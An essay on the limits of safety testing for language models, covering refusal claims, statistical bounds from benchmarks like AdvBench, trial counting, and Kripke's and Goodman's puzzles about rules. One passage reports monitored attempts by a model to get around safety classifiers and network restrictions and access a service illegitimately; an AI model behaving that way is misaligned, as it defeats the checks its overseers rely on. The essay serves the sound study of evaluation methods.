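# What Finite and Generated Test Suites Can Establish About All of a Model's Behaviour

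## Universal claims, and three ways to define a test suite

Developers learn how a language model behaves mostly by testing it. The model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text in reply. Its replies depend on billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can yet read those numbers the way a programmer reads code. So developers send the model prompts and check its replies. A set of such tests is a test suite. From the results, people make general claims about the model, such as that it adds correctly or refuses dangerous requests. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) points out that such claims implicitly concern a much larger family of tasks than the benchmark behind them. Software engineers studied the same gap between finite tests and general claims for ordinary programs in the 1970s, and their definitions still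 apply to language models.

### One claim, three readings

Someone who runs a test suite may then claim that "the model refuses every request of kind K", where K is, for example, requests to write a phishing e-mail, a message that tricks its reader into giving away a password. They may mean only that the model refused each request in the suite. Under this finite reading, the claim is a record of what happened and needs no inference. It is worth little by itself, because a program that looked up the tested prompts in a table and refused exactly those would also satisfy it.

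A rate claim goes further by stating that the model fails to refuse with probability at most p when requests of kind K come from a specified probability distribution. The distribution is part of the claim because the same model might comply with one in 10,000 of the requests that ordinary customers type and one in three of those that a determined attacker writes. Random sampling can support a rate claim, and statistical methods give a bound on p even when the sample contains no failures. Zhu, Hall and May's 1997 survey, *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, calls random testing "representative" when its distribution matches the way people use the software, and "nonrepresentative" when it uses any other distribution, such as a uniform one. Inferring a failure rate in use from nonrepresentative testing requires a further assumption linking the two distributions.

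A universal claim covers every member of K, including requests that nobody has written yet. It can be false while a strict rate claim is true. Suppose K held a million equally likely requests and the model complied with one of them. Its failure rate would be one in a million, but the universal claim would be false. If someone then posted that request on a forum, the distribution would shift towards it and the failure rate would no longer be low.

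A single phishing e-mail from the model refutes the universal claim, but no number of refusals proves it unless the tests exhaust K or some further assumption connects the tested requests with the rest. The standard statement of this point is the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark in 1972 that testing can show "the presence of bugs, but never their absence". Zhu and colleagues read the remark as an argument against relying on testing at all. Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, read it more mildly, as a description of the asymmetry between refuting a claim and proving it, and concluded that a theory of testing should concentrate on what can be inferred when a program passes its tests.

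All of this requires an oracle, which is a procedure for telling a pass from a failure. An oracle for addition is easy to build. In the set-up of Wu and colleagues, a judge compares the model's answer with a + b and returns an error if they differ. For refusals, the oracle is usually a person or a second model reading the reply, and either can make mistakes. A careless oracle may count a reply as a refusal because it opens with an apology, even if it then supplies the e-mail. An over-strict one may report a counterexample when the model only explained what phishing is. Testing researchers call this difficulty the oracle problem. Bougé credits one of them, Elaine Weyuker, with showing how much it matters, and concludes from her work that a test can contain only finitely many cases, each with a verdict that somebody can reach.

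### Lists, generators and templates

A test suite can be defined in three ways. An enumerated suite is a list, such as 200 phishing requests that a team has written one by one. A generated suite comes from a procedure. For every number n, a short program might produce a family of conversations in which n harmless exchanges come before the request for a phishing e-mail. A template suite comes from a form with gaps and a rule for filling them, such as "Write an e-mail telling the customer that [amount] dollars have left the account and that they must confirm their password", where the amount may be any positive whole number. Each concrete prompt that a generator or template produces is called an instance.

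The covered class of a list, generator or template is the set of inputs it can produce. For the list, that class is the 200 prompts. The team presumably meant them to represent a larger class, but the list doesn't show which one. The prompts are all phishing requests, all in English and all under fifty words, so the larger class could be all phishing requests, phishing requests in English or requests under fifty words, and a reader would have to ask the team which it meant.

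A generator or template works better here because its rule determines whether any given prompt is covered, even when the rule allows infinitely many prompts, as "any positive whole number" does. An evaluator can therefore state a universal claim about the covered class exactly, such as "the model refuses every instance of this template." Someone else can then try to refute it with an instance that the first evaluator never ran.

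A template can define a class exactly and still define the wrong one. The intended class is the set of situations the claim is meant to cover, here all phishing requests, and the template above misses nearly all of them. It contains no requests in Finnish, none for a text message instead of an e-mail, and none that present the task as part of a short story. Its instances differ only in a sum of money, which is probably the feature least likely to change the model's behaviour, so an evaluator could run ten million of them and learn little more than from ten.

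A covered class can also include cases outside K. Suppose the conversation generator picks harmless exchanges at random, and one of them has a security officer planning a phishing drill for her own staff. The request that follows then arguably falls outside K, and a model that helps has done nothing wrong.

Formal work on evaluation tends to set this gap aside. Wu and colleagues assume that the evaluator fully knows the target family of tasks, and leave the case where it is only partly specified to future work. The assumption holds for addition, where the family is all pairs of natural numbers. But nobody has a definition that specifies the family of phishing requests, or of "dangerous requests" generally, so whether the covered class matches the intended one remains a matter of judgement, however many tests the model passes.

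### What "never" can mean when outputs are random

A language model usually draws its reply at random, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If token i has score z_i, its probability is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. The exponential function is always positive, so in exact arithmetic every token has some chance of coming next. Every finite string of tokens, including a complete phishing e-mail, therefore has some chance of being the reply to any prompt.

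Many systems truncate, discarding unlikely tokens before sampling, and some always choose the most likely token. The claim "the model never complies with this prompt" can be true under these settings, but without them it is false of every model, however safe, so a universal claim in that form is useless.

The repair is to put a threshold on the probability of failure at each input: for every request x in K, the model fails on x with probability at most τ. Wu and colleagues define the risk of a task as the expected loss on it, and the worst-case risk as the largest risk (strictly, the supremum) over the whole family of tasks. If each prompt counts as a task and a failure counts as a loss of 1, the repaired claim is that the worst-case risk is at most τ. This threshold applies to each prompt separately, whereas a rate claim limits an average over prompts, which can be low even if the model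 fails often on a few of them.

The choice of τ depends on how many times people can try. If τ is one in 10,000, the model could satisfy the claim even though a user who submits the same prompt 10,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one phishing e-mail.

Refutation also becomes less conclusive. Under the same τ, a failure on the only attempt at a prompt chosen in advance is strong evidence against the claim, because its probability would be at most 1 in 10,000 if the claim were true. But one failure in 10,000 attempts is what we would expect from a model at the threshold, whether the attempts all used one prompt or each used a different one. A single counterexample refutes a universal claim about a deterministic program, but here testers have to sample the suspicious prompt repeatedly.

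### Reliable and valid criteria

In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart proved that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors in a program. This seems to contradict Dijkstra's remark of three years earlier. An ideal test is a set of inputs such that if the program succeeds on all of them, it is correct on every input. To find out when a test is ideal, Goodenough and Gerhart studied the rule the tester uses to choose it. This rule, called a selection criterion C, is a condition that a set of test inputs must meet, such as "the set makes the program execute every statement", and many different sets usually meet it.

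They defined two properties of a criterion, for a given program and specification:

- C is reliable if all the test sets that meet it agree: either the program passes every one of them or it fails every one.
- C is valid if, whenever the program is wrong on some input, at least one test set that meets C makes it fail.

To prove the theorem, let C be a criterion that is both reliable and valid, and let the program pass one test set T that meets C. Suppose the program were wrong on some input. By validity, some test set meeting C would make it fail, and by reliability, T would make it fail too. Since the program passed T, it is correct on every input, and if T is finite, a finite test has shown this. Dijkstra's remark still holds, because the passes alone do not establish correctness. Bougé describes such a test as a proof in two parts, first proving that the criterion is reliable and valid,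 and then running the test cases.

That proof is the hard part, as a tiny program in *Error Propagation and Elimination in Computer Programs* (Morell and Hamlet, 1981) illustrates. The program should return the larger of two numbers, a and b. If a is greater than b, it correctly returns a. Otherwise it returns −a, when it should return b. It correctly returns 1 for both (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and these two tests together execute every statement and every path. But for (2, 5) it returns −2 instead of 5. The criterion "execute every path" is valid here, because some sets that meet it, such as (1, −1) and (2, 5), expose the error. It is not reliable, because the tester may pick the set that passes.

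Reliability and validity also distinguish two ways a suite for a language model can mislead, assuming for simplicity that the model is deterministic. A fixed list can be treated as a criterion that only the list itself meets. This criterion is reliable because no other suite meets it and could give a different result. It is valid only if a model that fails anywhere in the intended class also fails somewhere on the list. The criterion "any 500 instances from this generator" is valid but unreliable if the model fails on a few of the instances the generator can produce, because some draws of 500 will catch a failure and others will miss it. If all the failures lie outside the covered class, every draw passes, so the criterion is reliable but invalid. Running more instances helps in the first case but not in the second.

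In 1980 Weyuker and Thomas Ostrand observed that, for any given program, every criterion is reliable, valid or both. Morell and Hamlet give the argument. If a criterion C is not valid, the program has an error but passes every test set that meets C, so C is reliable. If C is not reliable, the program fails on some test set that meets C, which is all that validity requires.

This made the definitions much less appealing. If a program is correct, every criterion is both reliable and valid, since there are no errors to find and all test sets pass. If it is incorrect, a criterion has both properties only if at least one test set meets it and every such set exposes an error. To know that a criterion has both properties for a program, a tester must therefore know that the program is correct or that no test set that meets the criterion could miss its errors, which is close to what the testing was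 supposed to establish. A criterion can also gain or lose these properties when the program changes. For example, any criterion is reliable for a program that is wrong on every input, but it may stop being reliable once most of the program is repaired.

William Howden had used a simpler definition in 1976. He called a test set reliable for a program if correctness on that set implies correctness on the whole domain, the same condition that defines an ideal test. A finite reliable test set always exists, because any set is reliable if the program is correct, and any set containing an input on which the program fails is reliable if it is not. But Howden showed that no general procedure can find such a set for all programs and specifications.

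Morell and Hamlet trace results of this kind to the halting problem, Alan Turing's theorem that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Given any program M, we can write a second program that takes a number n, runs M for n steps, and returns 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. If the specification requires 0 for every n, the second program is correct exactly when M runs forever. A procedure that produced a finite reliable test set for every such program would therefore let us decide whether any M stops by running those tests, which Turing's theorem rules out.

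The argument applies only to programs with unlimited inputs. A language model with a fixed limit on prompt length accepts only finitely many prompts, so we can in principle check a deterministic model by testing them all. This procedure is computable but impractical, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^5000 prompts of 1,000 tokens.

Howden's result still allows for success on restricted kinds of program. Chow, in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, accepts that the general problem has no solution and turns to the control structures that such machines can model. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976), a technical report from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, proves that finitely many test points are enough to decide whether two programs are equivalent if both belong to a known finite set. For each pair of programs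 in the set that are not equivalent, the tester can choose an input on which they differ, and together these inputs distinguish every such pair. In both cases the tester knows something about the program before testing it. Bernot (1992), in *A Theory of Test Selection from Formal Specifications*, treats such prior assumptions as test hypotheses, which express the gap between passing the tests and being correct.

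## A fixed list of prompts: what no failures in 520 shows

AdvBench is a public list of harmful requests like "Tell me how to build a bomb". Zou, Wang and colleagues used it to develop attacks on chatbots in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Their paper describes 500 requests, but the public file has 520. Suppose a developer sends each of the 520 to a model once, and a judge finds no harmful replies.

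### What follows with certainty

If the judge made no mistakes, the developer knows that the model gave one harmless reply to each of the 520 requests. The developer can't conclude anything with certainty about other requests, or much about the same requests sent again, because most models draw their replies at random.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much repeating a request matters. They sent 313 requests from StrongREJECT, another public list, to five openly available models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it replied once to each and always chose its most likely token. When they drew 10,000 random replies per request, it answered 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once. Olmo-3-7B did best of the five, but its share still rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

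With so many replies, the judge's own errors matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag about 63% of the requests even if the model never misbehaved. The Olmo result makes false alarms a less likely explanation. A false-alarm rate of about 1 in 50,000 would produce all of Olmo's 17.9%, so the judge's rate on Olmo's replies can't have been much higher. At the same rate, false alarms could account for only about 18 of Llama's 74 percentage points, though the judge may have wrongly flagged Llama's replies more often.

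### If the prompts were random draws

To say anything about untested requests, the developer needs an assumption. The usual one is that the 520 requests are independent draws from some distribution of harmful requests, and that the model fails on each draw with the same unknown probability p. The model then passes one test with probability 1 − p and all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n.

A model that fails once in 1,000 draws has a 0.999^520, or 59.4%, chance of producing no failures in 520 draws. If that failure rate is unacceptable, this result is a false certification, meaning that the suite passes a model that should not have passed.

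The same formula gives an upper bound on p. The chance of seeing no failures is 5% when (1 − p)^520 = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/520), or 0.57% (about 1 in 174). At any higher failure rate, that chance would be below 5%, so the developer can report 0.57% as an upper bound at 95% confidence.

A shortcut is to approximate the bound as 3/n. This works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983. For 520 prompts, it gives roughly 0.58%.

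The 95% means that if many evaluators tested models this way, at most 5% of them would compute a bound below their model's true failure rate. It is not the probability that this particular model fails less than 0.57% of the time. To calculate that probability, the evaluator would first have to specify how likely each possible failure rate was before the test.

The Clopper-Pearson interval (1934) extends the formula above to any number of failures. For k failures in n trials, its one-sided upper bound is the failure rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing k or fewer failures. One failure in 520 raises the bound from 0.57% to 0.91%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the interval to sampled model outputs and notes that the bounds can change abruptly as samples accumulate, instead of narrowing steadily. The interval also has a lower end, which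 is zero when no failures are seen, because that result is compatible with a model that never fails. Evaluators who report both ends usually allow a 2.5% chance of error at each, which raises the upper end for no failures in 520 to 0.71%. A report should therefore state whether its bound is one-sided or two-sided.

### How far a clean sheet should change someone's mind

A regulator can't tell from a bound how much more confident to be after the test than before it. Kaur tries to calculate this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (July 2026). Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the laboratory of a security company. The mathematics is elementary, as the paper acknowledges, so readers can check it without trusting the company. Recomputing the figures used here confirms them, except that one passage gives the requirement as more than 2,995 prompts, when 2,995 are enough.

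Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under one, the model produces harmful replies at some elevated rate p. Under the other, it does so at half that rate, supposedly the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio of a clean sheet is its probability under the elevated rate divided by its probability under the lower one:

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

The new odds of the elevated rate are the earlier odds multiplied by this number. For p = 1 in 1,000 and 520 prompts, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely would lower their probability for the elevated rate from 50% to 44%. For p = 1 in 100, the ratio is 0.073, and the same person would go from 50% to 7%.

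The table gives the chance that a model with each harm rate passes all 520 prompts, and the number of clean prompts that different standards require.

| | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clean sheet on 520 prompts | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% | 99.5% |
| Prompts to hold false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Prompts to halve the odds of the elevated rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
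| Prompts to cut those odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Prompts to cut those odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Kaur uses the 1-in-100 column to defend benchmarks against critics who consider them nearly worthless. If a model gave harmful replies to 1% of requests, 520 independent draws would almost certainly include at least one. Finding no failures therefore cuts the odds of that rate to less than a tenth, which Kaur considers a stronger claim than any that developers now make in their system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Of the eight public suites in the review, seven have the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of false certification below 5% at this rate. The developer has to decide which rate the test should rule out, but doesn't have to know the true rate in advance. For everyday harms, where one failure in 100 would already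 be serious, a list of modest size can rule out that rate.

At this rate, a fixed list could also meet a stricter standard. Kaur imagines a regulator who starts with even odds that a model is unsafe and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That regulator should require the odds to fall to a hundredth, which takes 915 prompts. AdvBench is too short, but a list twice as long would be enough.

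One claim in this defence is weaker than it sounds, because it compares strong evidence of safety with slightly weaker evidence of safety. Kaur correctly calculates that, if the elevated rate is 1% and the alternative is half that, finding no failures in 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as finding one, measured on a logarithmic scale. But we would expect about five failures at the elevated rate and between two and three at the lower one, so even a single failure is evidence for the lower rate. If the elevated rate is 1 in 1,000, a single failure does point to it, and provides 1.7 times as much evidence as no failures.

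The negative result comes from the rest of the table. The number of prompts needed grows in inverse proportion to the harm rate, so for a rare enough harm no practical list is long enough. Kaur sets the limit at 100,000 prompts. With a list that long, finding no failures can at least halve the odds that the harm rate is elevated only if the elevated rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000, or 1 in 72,000. Below that rate, a more varied list of the same length would not help either, as long as the prompts behave like independent draws. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is this rare, since nobody has measured the rates well enough. But if a harm may be that rare, Kaur advises evaluators to stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

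Developers already report failures that a list of this length would probably miss. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 5 in internal use and found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and a few attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions. These failures differ from answering a harmful request, but at a rate of 1 in 10,000, even 520 tests suited to detecting them would show no failures about 95% of the time.

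The limit of 100,000 prompts assumes a particular budget, and a developer willing to run a million could lower the boundary tenfold. The limit also applies only to testers who sample from the unmodified model. Angell and colleagues need far fewer samples because they alter the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, so that it gives harmful replies more often. They sample from the altered model and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. On average, the weighted results equal the original model's harm rate on the request being tested.

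With 500 samples, the method can estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no failures. But the method works on one request at a time and could miss a kind of harmful reply that the altered model rarely gives. Angell and colleagues also extrapolate from tested to unseen requests, which again requires the unseen requests to resemble the tested ones.

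### What counts as one trial

All of these formulas need a value for n, and it is easy to count the wrong thing. One example is the model card for Claude 2, which Anthropic released in July 2023 and has since replaced. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version* reported that Anthropic had tried 328 harmful prompts and judged four of the responses harmful. That looks like a failure rate of 4 in 328, or 1.2%.

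But the card also states, as Kaur points out, that Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The four failures are prompts with a flagged response, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, there were between four and twenty, so the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%. The exact 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. That interval is informative, but the rate per response is the one that matters to users, because they receive responses.

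Treating the 1,640 responses as independent trials would not solve the problem, because the five responses to each prompt tend to resemble each other. If they always agreed, Anthropic would have had only 328 separate observations. Prompts can also resemble each other, which reduces the information in a list in the same way.

In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026), an independent researcher, deliberately uses the single response as the unit of analysis. Broadwater sent about 225 prompts to four models, repeating each prompt 20 to 100 times depending on how much randomness the settings allowed. Models that looked similar after three or fewer responses per prompt had substantially different failure rates when sampled more. Repeated sampling is useful to someone who expects users to send the same requests many times. But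 even 100 responses to each of 225 prompts, 22,500 in total, cover only 225 requests, and a developer learns little from them about any other request.

Later Anthropic reports use other units. The *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from 2025, counts single responses and gives a harmless-response rate of 98.76%, plus or minus 0.29 points. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another model review them for misleading behaviour. The session is the right unit for a claim about how often a session contains a lie, however many replies it includes.

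The count of trials can be furthest off when a person is trying to break the model. An expert may send 100 prompts, basing each one on the last reply. Kaur counts this whole campaign as one trial because the attempts depend on each other. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first.

One failed campaign can still provide as much evidence of safety as thousands of clean prompts from a list. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were (0.1/0.9 = 1/9). At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, a list would need about 4,400 clean prompts to lower the odds as much. But if the campaign succeeds against 85% of safe models instead of 10%, its failure lowers the odds by only a third. These success rates are Kaur's illustrations.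 To measure real ones, a laboratory has to try its campaign on a model it knows is unsafe, and almost no laboratories publish the result.

### A hand-picked list is not a random sample

The 0.57% bound requires prompts drawn at random from some distribution, and AdvBench's were not, so p isn't the failure rate of any definite set of requests. The list's contents weaken the bound further. *The AI Safety Illusion* reports that over 70% of AdvBench's entries exceed a similarity score of 0.9, and that more than 11% are near-duplicates with a score above 0.99. The requests are also blunt, and Zou and colleagues observe that public chatbots refuse some obviously inappropriate requests when users make them directly. A model's failure rate is therefore probably lower on AdvBench than on harmful requests in general, and the rate in real use may differ from both. Because the list is public, a developer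 can also train a model to refuse these 520 requests, on purpose or by accident, without making it refuse others.

To make the bound meaningful, a developer can write a much larger pool of prompts, say 50,000, and pick 520 of them at random. The bound then applies to the failure rate across the pool, even if many of its prompts are alike, because random selection makes the trials independent. It still doesn't cover requests outside the pool. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep test collections under controlled access, which would make it harder to train models on them.

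Other uses of a list need no sampling assumption. A single harmful reply refutes the claim that a model refuses every harmful request, however that request got onto the list. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, similarly argue that a success proves that a model has a capability, while a failure is only weak evidence that it lacks it. In one example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a certain kind of memory error in a security benchmark. After another team changed the software through which the model worked, it exploited 71% on its first attempt.

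Developers can also use a list to compare two versions of a model on the same prompts. If the new version fails on twelve prompts that the old one handled, they can read those twelve and look for a cause. It is harder to conclude that one version is safer on new requests. Kaur estimates that AdvBench would detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% only 22.6% of the time, and that detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,679 prompts per model. That calculation treats the two sets of results as separate samples. Running both versions on the same prompts should make the difference somewhat easier to detect, because a prompt that is difficult for one version tends to be difficult for the other.

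Large regressions are easier to spot. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Thinking scored 99.8% on one of the company's tests and its successor, GPT-5.5, scored 96.3%. On a list of 520 prompts, that would be a change from 1 failure to 19. OpenAI doesn't describe exactly what the test measures, and GPT-5.2-Thinking had scored 97.1%, so GPT-5.4's score may have been the unusual one. But a developer would want to know about such a change before release, whatever distribution the prompts came from.

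A fixed list of prompts becomes less informative as models improve. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* calls Anthropic's test of harmful requests saturated, with Claude Opus 4.5 scoring 99.78%. Such a test can still show a decline but almost no improvement. Developers then revise the prompts, which makes comparisons with older models less exact. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a harmless-response rate of 97.84% for that model, 1.4 points below Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had added a category on illegal and controlled substances and rearranged some others. Unless Anthropic ran the older model on the revised test, some of the decline may come from the new prompts.

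## The addition series: why examples do not determine a rule

Addition is easier to reason about than harmful requests, because its intended class is exactly defined and a short program can check any answer. But a finite set of correct answers still doesn't determine which function produced them.

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the standard example in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has only added numbers below 57. She works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects that she should have answered 5, because by "plus" she has always meant another function, quus. Quus gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her earlier answers fit quus as well as plus.

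The whole numbers from 0 to 56 form 57 × 57 = 3,249 ordered pairs, and a program that computes quus would pass a suite that tests all of them. Adding 68 + 57 to the suite would catch that program, but not one that starts answering 5 when a number reaches 1,000. For any finite suite, someone can pick a pair outside it, change the answer to that pair alone, and get a function that passes every test but isn't addition. Passing the tests can identify one function only if the tester already knows something that rules out the others, as in the proofs for certain data types and state machines.

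### What the system computes and what the author meant

Kripke's sceptic accepts that the woman can add, but asks which fact makes it true that she meant plus. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, the sceptic grants her a perfect memory and access to every fact about her past behaviour and her mind. If nobody can find the right fact even then, the sceptic concludes that none exists. Kripke called the quus hypothesis wild, and he rejected as "insane and intolerable" the further conclusion that nobody means anything by any word, but he thought the challenge needed an answer.

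A tester's doubt is usually more ordinary than Kripke's. The tester wants to know which function the program computes, and there is a fact about how it will answer 68 + 57 that the tester doesn't know yet. Kripke's question is about which function, or which class of cases, the person who wrote the suite meant.

The author's intention and the system's behaviour can each be unclear while the other is settled. An author may plainly mean addition while the system computes quus. The intention may also be unclear even when the system's behaviour is fully known. Suppose two colleagues inherit a list of harmful requests. One takes it to stand for requests that would hurt somebody, the other for requests for help in breaking the law. They agree about every request on the list but disagree when a user asks how to join a peaceful march that the local government has banned. A model that helps passes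 on the first reading and fails on the second.

### Green, grue and the claims a suite confirms

Nelson Goodman, another American philosopher, had raised a similar problem about evidence in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He invented the word "grue" for anything that is green and examined before a certain future time t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two hypotheses predict different colours for an emerald first examined after t.

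Goodman wrote that "regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere". He concluded that instances support a generalisation only if its predicates are fit for projection, meaning extension from observed cases to new ones. A piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but one man in a room who is a third son does not support the claim that all the men in the room are, although the two claims have the same grammatical form.

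As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, "grue" can't be dismissed as rigged just because its definition mentions a time. Let "bleen" mean examined before t and blue, or otherwise green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as examined before t and grue, or otherwise bleen, so to that speaker "green" is the word that mentions a time. Goodman's own solution is to prefer the hypothesis with better entrenched predicates when two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well. "Green" is better entrenched than "grue" because people have used it far more often in predictions, both successful and unsuccessful.

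The same construction works for a test suite. We can call a model list-safe if it refuses every harmful request on AdvBench and complies with every other harmful request. If a model refuses all 520 AdvBench prompts, each refusal is an instance of both "the model refuses harmful requests" and "the model is list-safe", but the two hypotheses make opposite predictions about the next harmful request from outside the list.

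Most people would still bet on the first because "refuses" is the more entrenched predicate. People have long used it to predict what other people will do, and someone who turned down 520 requests for help with crimes would probably turn down another. It has a much shorter record with language models. A developer who trained a model on the public list might produce one that is close to list-safe, so the odd predicate could sometimes be the accurate one.

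Random selection removes part of the difficulty. An evaluator who draws prompts at random from a large secret pool can support a claim about how often a behaviour occurs in that pool without deciding which predicates are projectible. The full problem remains for prompts outside the pool. For example, random draws from the sums of numbers below 57 can never distinguish quus from addition, because the two functions agree on all of those sums.

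### Writing the rule down

An author who worries about being misread can publish a rule instead of examples. A generator that produces any two whole numbers, with an oracle that computes a + b, can check answers to 68 + 57 as well as 12 + 10. This seems to settle what the author meant for every case, including those nobody has run.

Kripke considers a version of this reply. The woman might say that she follows an instruction: to add x and y, count out x marbles, count out y marbles, put the heaps together and count all the marbles. The sceptic answers that by "count" she may have meant "quount", which agrees with counting for the heaps she has handled but differs from it for larger ones. If she explains "count" with a further rule, the sceptic reinterprets that one too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, either the explanations go on for ever,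 or she stops at some rule and has to say why that one, unlike the rest, cannot be reinterpreted.

A program runs without anyone having to interpret it, so it is a better candidate for determining the rule than a sentence in somebody's head. But it fixes only the verdicts. Suppose the author writes the oracle in Java with the language's ordinary integer type. It adds correctly until a sum exceeds 2,147,483,647. When the sum should be 2,147,483,648, it returns −2,147,483,648. Programmers meet this kind of quus in practice. Everyone would call it a bug, which they could not do if the program itself determined what its author meant.

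John McDowell and Barry Stroud argue that the regress rests on a mistake, because Kripke's sceptic assumes that understanding a rule always requires interpreting it. On Alexander Miller's account, which draws on McDowell, people trained in a practice apply its rules directly, with no further rule in between. That seems right about how people add. It also gives evaluators a practical test. They can have several trained judges mark new cases independently and see whether the judges agree. Kripke, in the solution he draws from Wittgenstein, also offers agreement in enough cases as our ground for saying that someone means addition. The colleagues with the inherited list would discover their disagreement through such a test if the cases included a banned march.

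### What the system would have answered

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if somebody did. Philosophers call such a property a disposition. By the same reasoning, the woman means plus if she would answer any query with the sum, including queries she never meets. This reply looks very strong for a language model. If the model always chooses the most likely token, its weights and settings fix its answer to every prompt within its length limit, including prompts that no one will send.

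Kripke objected that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that the woman would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to add them. Let skaddition be the function that agrees with addition on every pair she could handle and gives 5 for every other pair. Her dispositions fit both functions. Simon Blackburn answered that we credit a glass with a disposition to break on the star Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass could be there without changing its nature, whereas adding arbitrarily large numbers would take a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody concludes from this that she has the potential to be world champion.

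This objection matters little to a tester. A model has no disposition to add two numbers too long to fit in its prompt, but no user can submit them either, so the tester can limit the universal claim to prompts the model accepts.

Kripke's other objection, about mistakes, matters more. Suppose a man always forgets to carry, so he answers 28 to 19 + 19. If his dispositions determine what he means, he means a function without carrying and has answered correctly. Jared Warren has proposed counting only the answers that a clear-headed person gives in normal conditions, and requiring the share of wrong ones to shrink towards zero as the number of queries grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that normal conditions would have to exclude every case in which the person means some other function and keeps getting it wrong, and that it is hard to see how to exclude those cases without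 mentioning what the person means.

A model that never carries likewise computes the carry-free function perfectly. To call 28 an error, the tester needs a standard from outside the model, which has to come from the author's intention. So a system's dispositions determine which function it computes on the inputs it accepts, but they can't serve as the oracle. They also don't reduce the amount of testing needed, because a suite reveals only the dispositions it triggers.

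### Simpler and more natural rules

The reply closest to common sense is that quus is a silly function and plus is not. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, tried to justify this reply. Someone who adds goes on in the same way when the numbers get big, while someone who quadds does something different. To explain "the same way", Lewis ranked properties by how natural they are. Unit electric charge is perfectly natural, green is less so, and grue less again. When several interpretations fit what a person does, the person means the one with the more natural content, other things being equal. Quaddition is "worse by a disjunction", because its definition needs an "or". Lewis allowed that somebody could intend to quadd, but thought it would take special effort.

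This works fairly well for inferring what the author of a suite meant. Readers of 3,249 correct sums will assume addition, and they will nearly always be right. Boghossian doubts that any one notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Others object that the woman knows what she means by "plus" without having to find the simplest hypothesis about her own past. These objections matter more for a theory of meaning than for someone reading another person's test suite, who has to infer the intention anyway.

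Naturalness is much weaker evidence about the tested system. Lewis's principle is for interpreting thinkers, and it does not rule out that training could produce a network that computes an unnatural function. The tester would also have to assume that training favours the functions people find simple. Simplicity also depends on vocabulary, as Lewis showed in discussing laws of nature. Someone can take any theory, however complicated, and introduce a predicate F that applies to exactly the things in worlds where the theory holds. The whole theory can then be stated as "everything is F". Lewis prevented this by allowing only perfectly natural properties as basic terms. Nobody has a corresponding list for the features that a neural network computes with.

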